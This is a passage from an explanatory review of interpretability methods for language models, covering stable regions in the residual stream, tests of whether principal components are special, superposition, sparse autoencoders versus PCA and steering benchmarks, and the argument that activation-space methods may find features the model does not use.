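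### Stable regions

Distance on a PCA plot is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the states A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer, at the last token. They inserted states from the straight line between A and B into the run for the first prompt, and measured how far the final state moved:

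d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F is the rest of the model, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the model responded evenly, d would rise in a straight line.

For prompts with different continuations, the final state moved unevenly as α increased. In one pair, the prompts differed only in the last word. The most likely next word was "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the ranges where it hardly moved stable regions. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the final state moved at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both states were in the same region.

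Suppose four states lie at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on such a line, with a boundary at 0.5. The middle two would look most alike on a plot because they are only 0.2 apart, but they lead to different outputs. The first two are 0.4 apart and lead to almost the same output.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and sharpened during training. Models with random weights produced almost straight lines, so the regions come from training. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

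In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues found related boundaries in newer models. They moved along a circle through two states, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed with the angle. They usually found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed rapidly, between two recorded states, but usually not between two synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as recorded ones. The barrier's height distinguished recorded pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

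A steering push that stays within one of these regions may do nothing, even if its direction is important. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese using either the best single strength for all tokens or a strength chosen for each token so that the state landed where the output changed most slowly. On general web text, the second method raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share of tokens in other scripts from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that steering works by moving states between regions. Researchers should therefore try a range of strengths before concluding that a component has no effect.

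### Whether principal components are special to the network

Researchers can also use stable regions to test whether a network treats some directions differently from others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states at an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They did the same for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

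Let u and w be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each scaled so that 1 is just enough to cross the threshold alone. The researchers fitted the boundary with

uᵖ + wᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture crosses the threshold at the same total size as either direction alone, so the two directions aren't special. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push. For an even mixture, the push has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which gives the last column of this table.

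| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Direction optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Average difference between random pairs of states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

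Differences between random pairs are the strictest control, because they vary in the same way as real states but don't represent any concept. Principal components behaved like these controls. The result for concept directions held in six language models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts.

An exponent of 2 means that the network responds to the components no differently than to their mixtures, as we would expect if each component is a blend of several features. Components with this exponent could still have large effects, because the scaling removes differences in strength. The evidence is limited because the components came from five-token prompts at one early layer, and the extra push for concept directions is small. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found directions with a high exponent that did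 not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature.

### More features than dimensions

Components may also blend features for a more basic reason. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so PCA can return at most d components. Many researchers think language models represent far more features than that by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. This works if few features are active at once, because they then interfere only a little with one another.

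The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, each equally often. The mean is (0, 0), and the covariance matrix has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The variance is therefore the same in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions are equally good principal components. PCA can't find the three features because the covariance matrix contains no information about their directions.

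A sparse autoencoder can recover the three features' activations. When only f₁ is active, the dot products of the state with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct activations. The method depends on sparsity, though. If f₁ and f₂ are active together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so this simple version recovers only half of each active feature's value.

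In a real SAE, training chooses the directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

where z holds the feature activations and σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The rows of W_dec are the feature directions, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes using many of them. PCA is a related special case. *Position* (2025) cites the result that if both steps are linear and z is shorter than x, no autoencoder has a smaller error than PCA.

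*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares the two methods by having a language model explain each direction, then scoring how well the explanation predicts the direction's activations. In early layers, SAE features scored far better than principal components, ICA components, single neurons and random directions. This advantage shrank with depth, and SAE features scored about the same as ICA components by layer 4 and almost no better than any of the alternatives in the last layer. Such scores are also weak evidence that a model learned the features, because Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores from large transformers with random weights.

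### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

SAEs reconstruct states imperfectly, so putting a reconstruction back into the model changes more than the feature under study. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after they change a feature. Delisle and Tan found that a dominant PC1 can make reconstructions look much better than they are.

More troublingly, states assembled from SAE features don't behave like real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced the active features of real states with others that were active about equally often. They then added small perturbations and measured how soon the final layer reacted. The synthetic states were less stable than real ones. Choosing features with realistic angles between them made the synthetic states more stable, but still not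 as stable as real ones. So a list of features and their strengths leaves out some information about which features occur together.

SAEs have also done poorly as practical tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering Gemma 2 models towards them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two models, and a language model rated the steered answers for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. Simple prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods such as the difference of means did best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

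The comparison included PCA, but in a form that put it at a disadvantage. It used PC1 of the states from texts that contained the concept. PCA subtracts the mean of those states first, which removes whatever they have in common, and that may include much of the concept itself.

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had chosen its SAE features badly. They matched features to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but still not nearly as well as prompting. This is convincing evidence that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have one for any given concept, because the researchers kept only the 50 best matches and had already filtered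 out features that seemed unlikely to steer well.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argued that the trouble lies deeper than the choice between PCA and SAEs. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the states, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Their argument has four steps:

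1. States contain structure that the model doesn't use.
2. The model uses structure that doesn't stand out in the states.
3. A method that receives only the states of one layer has no information about how later layers use them, so it can't tell the two apart.
4. Such a method will therefore probably find features of the activations, which may differ from those of the model.

For the first step, they imagine a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If all the data happen to lie on a complicated curve, the model's internal states will lie on a curve too. A researcher could easily mistake that curve for something the model had learned.

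For the second, they imagine a layer of ten units that computes x². Later layers use only one weighted sum of the ten activations, so only one direction matters and the nine perpendicular to it have no effect. The later weights determine which direction matters, so it can't be identified from the activations alone. Those weights are easy to look up in this small case, but a large layer may run tens of thousands of such calculations in overlapping groups of units, which makes the important directions hard to find.

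In another example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features would learn one for each kind of object, because then only one feature is active at a time, while separate features for colour and shape would need two active at once. PCA would do better if the directions for colour and shape were at right angles and had different variances, because each would get its own component. If the variances were equal, the components would be arbitrary mixtures of colour and shape.

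Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that SAEs don't always combine features in this way. If three features from each of two groups were active at once, separate features would need six active entries and combined ones nine, so an SAE would learn the separate ones. They argue that in both cases sparsity determines which features the SAE learns, regardless of which ones the model uses.

One reader of the post ran PCA on a layer like the one in the x² example and found that PC2 was fairly close to x², but agreed that this wasn't a helpful account of the network. Another noted that PCA finds the right direction if it runs on gradients instead of activations. This supports the argument, because gradients measure how the output responds to each activation and so contain information about later layers that the activations lack. The post recommends using gradients, several layers at once, or the weights.

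Some readers thought the examples did not justify the title. One objected that a layer's states contain everything the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Another argued that learning that a model represents red and square is valuable even if the model divides up the concepts differently. The authors answered that the same defence would apply to single neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the purpose of the method is to find the right way to divide it up.

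That answer is a strong argument against anyone who wants to reverse-engineer a network, but a weaker one against someone who wants to know which states are common, because that person is trying to describe the statistical structure of the states. The difficulty begins when they go on to explain how the network works.

The most practical reply was to look for features in the states first, then test them by steering, by shuffling the data and by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. The authors answered that steering gives some evidence that a feature has an effect, but can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to one. In the example of the coloured shapes, pushing a state along the "blue square" direction would make later layers respond to both blue and square, so the feature would pass a steering test. To discover that the model treats the two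 separately, a researcher would have to think of changing the colour without the shape.
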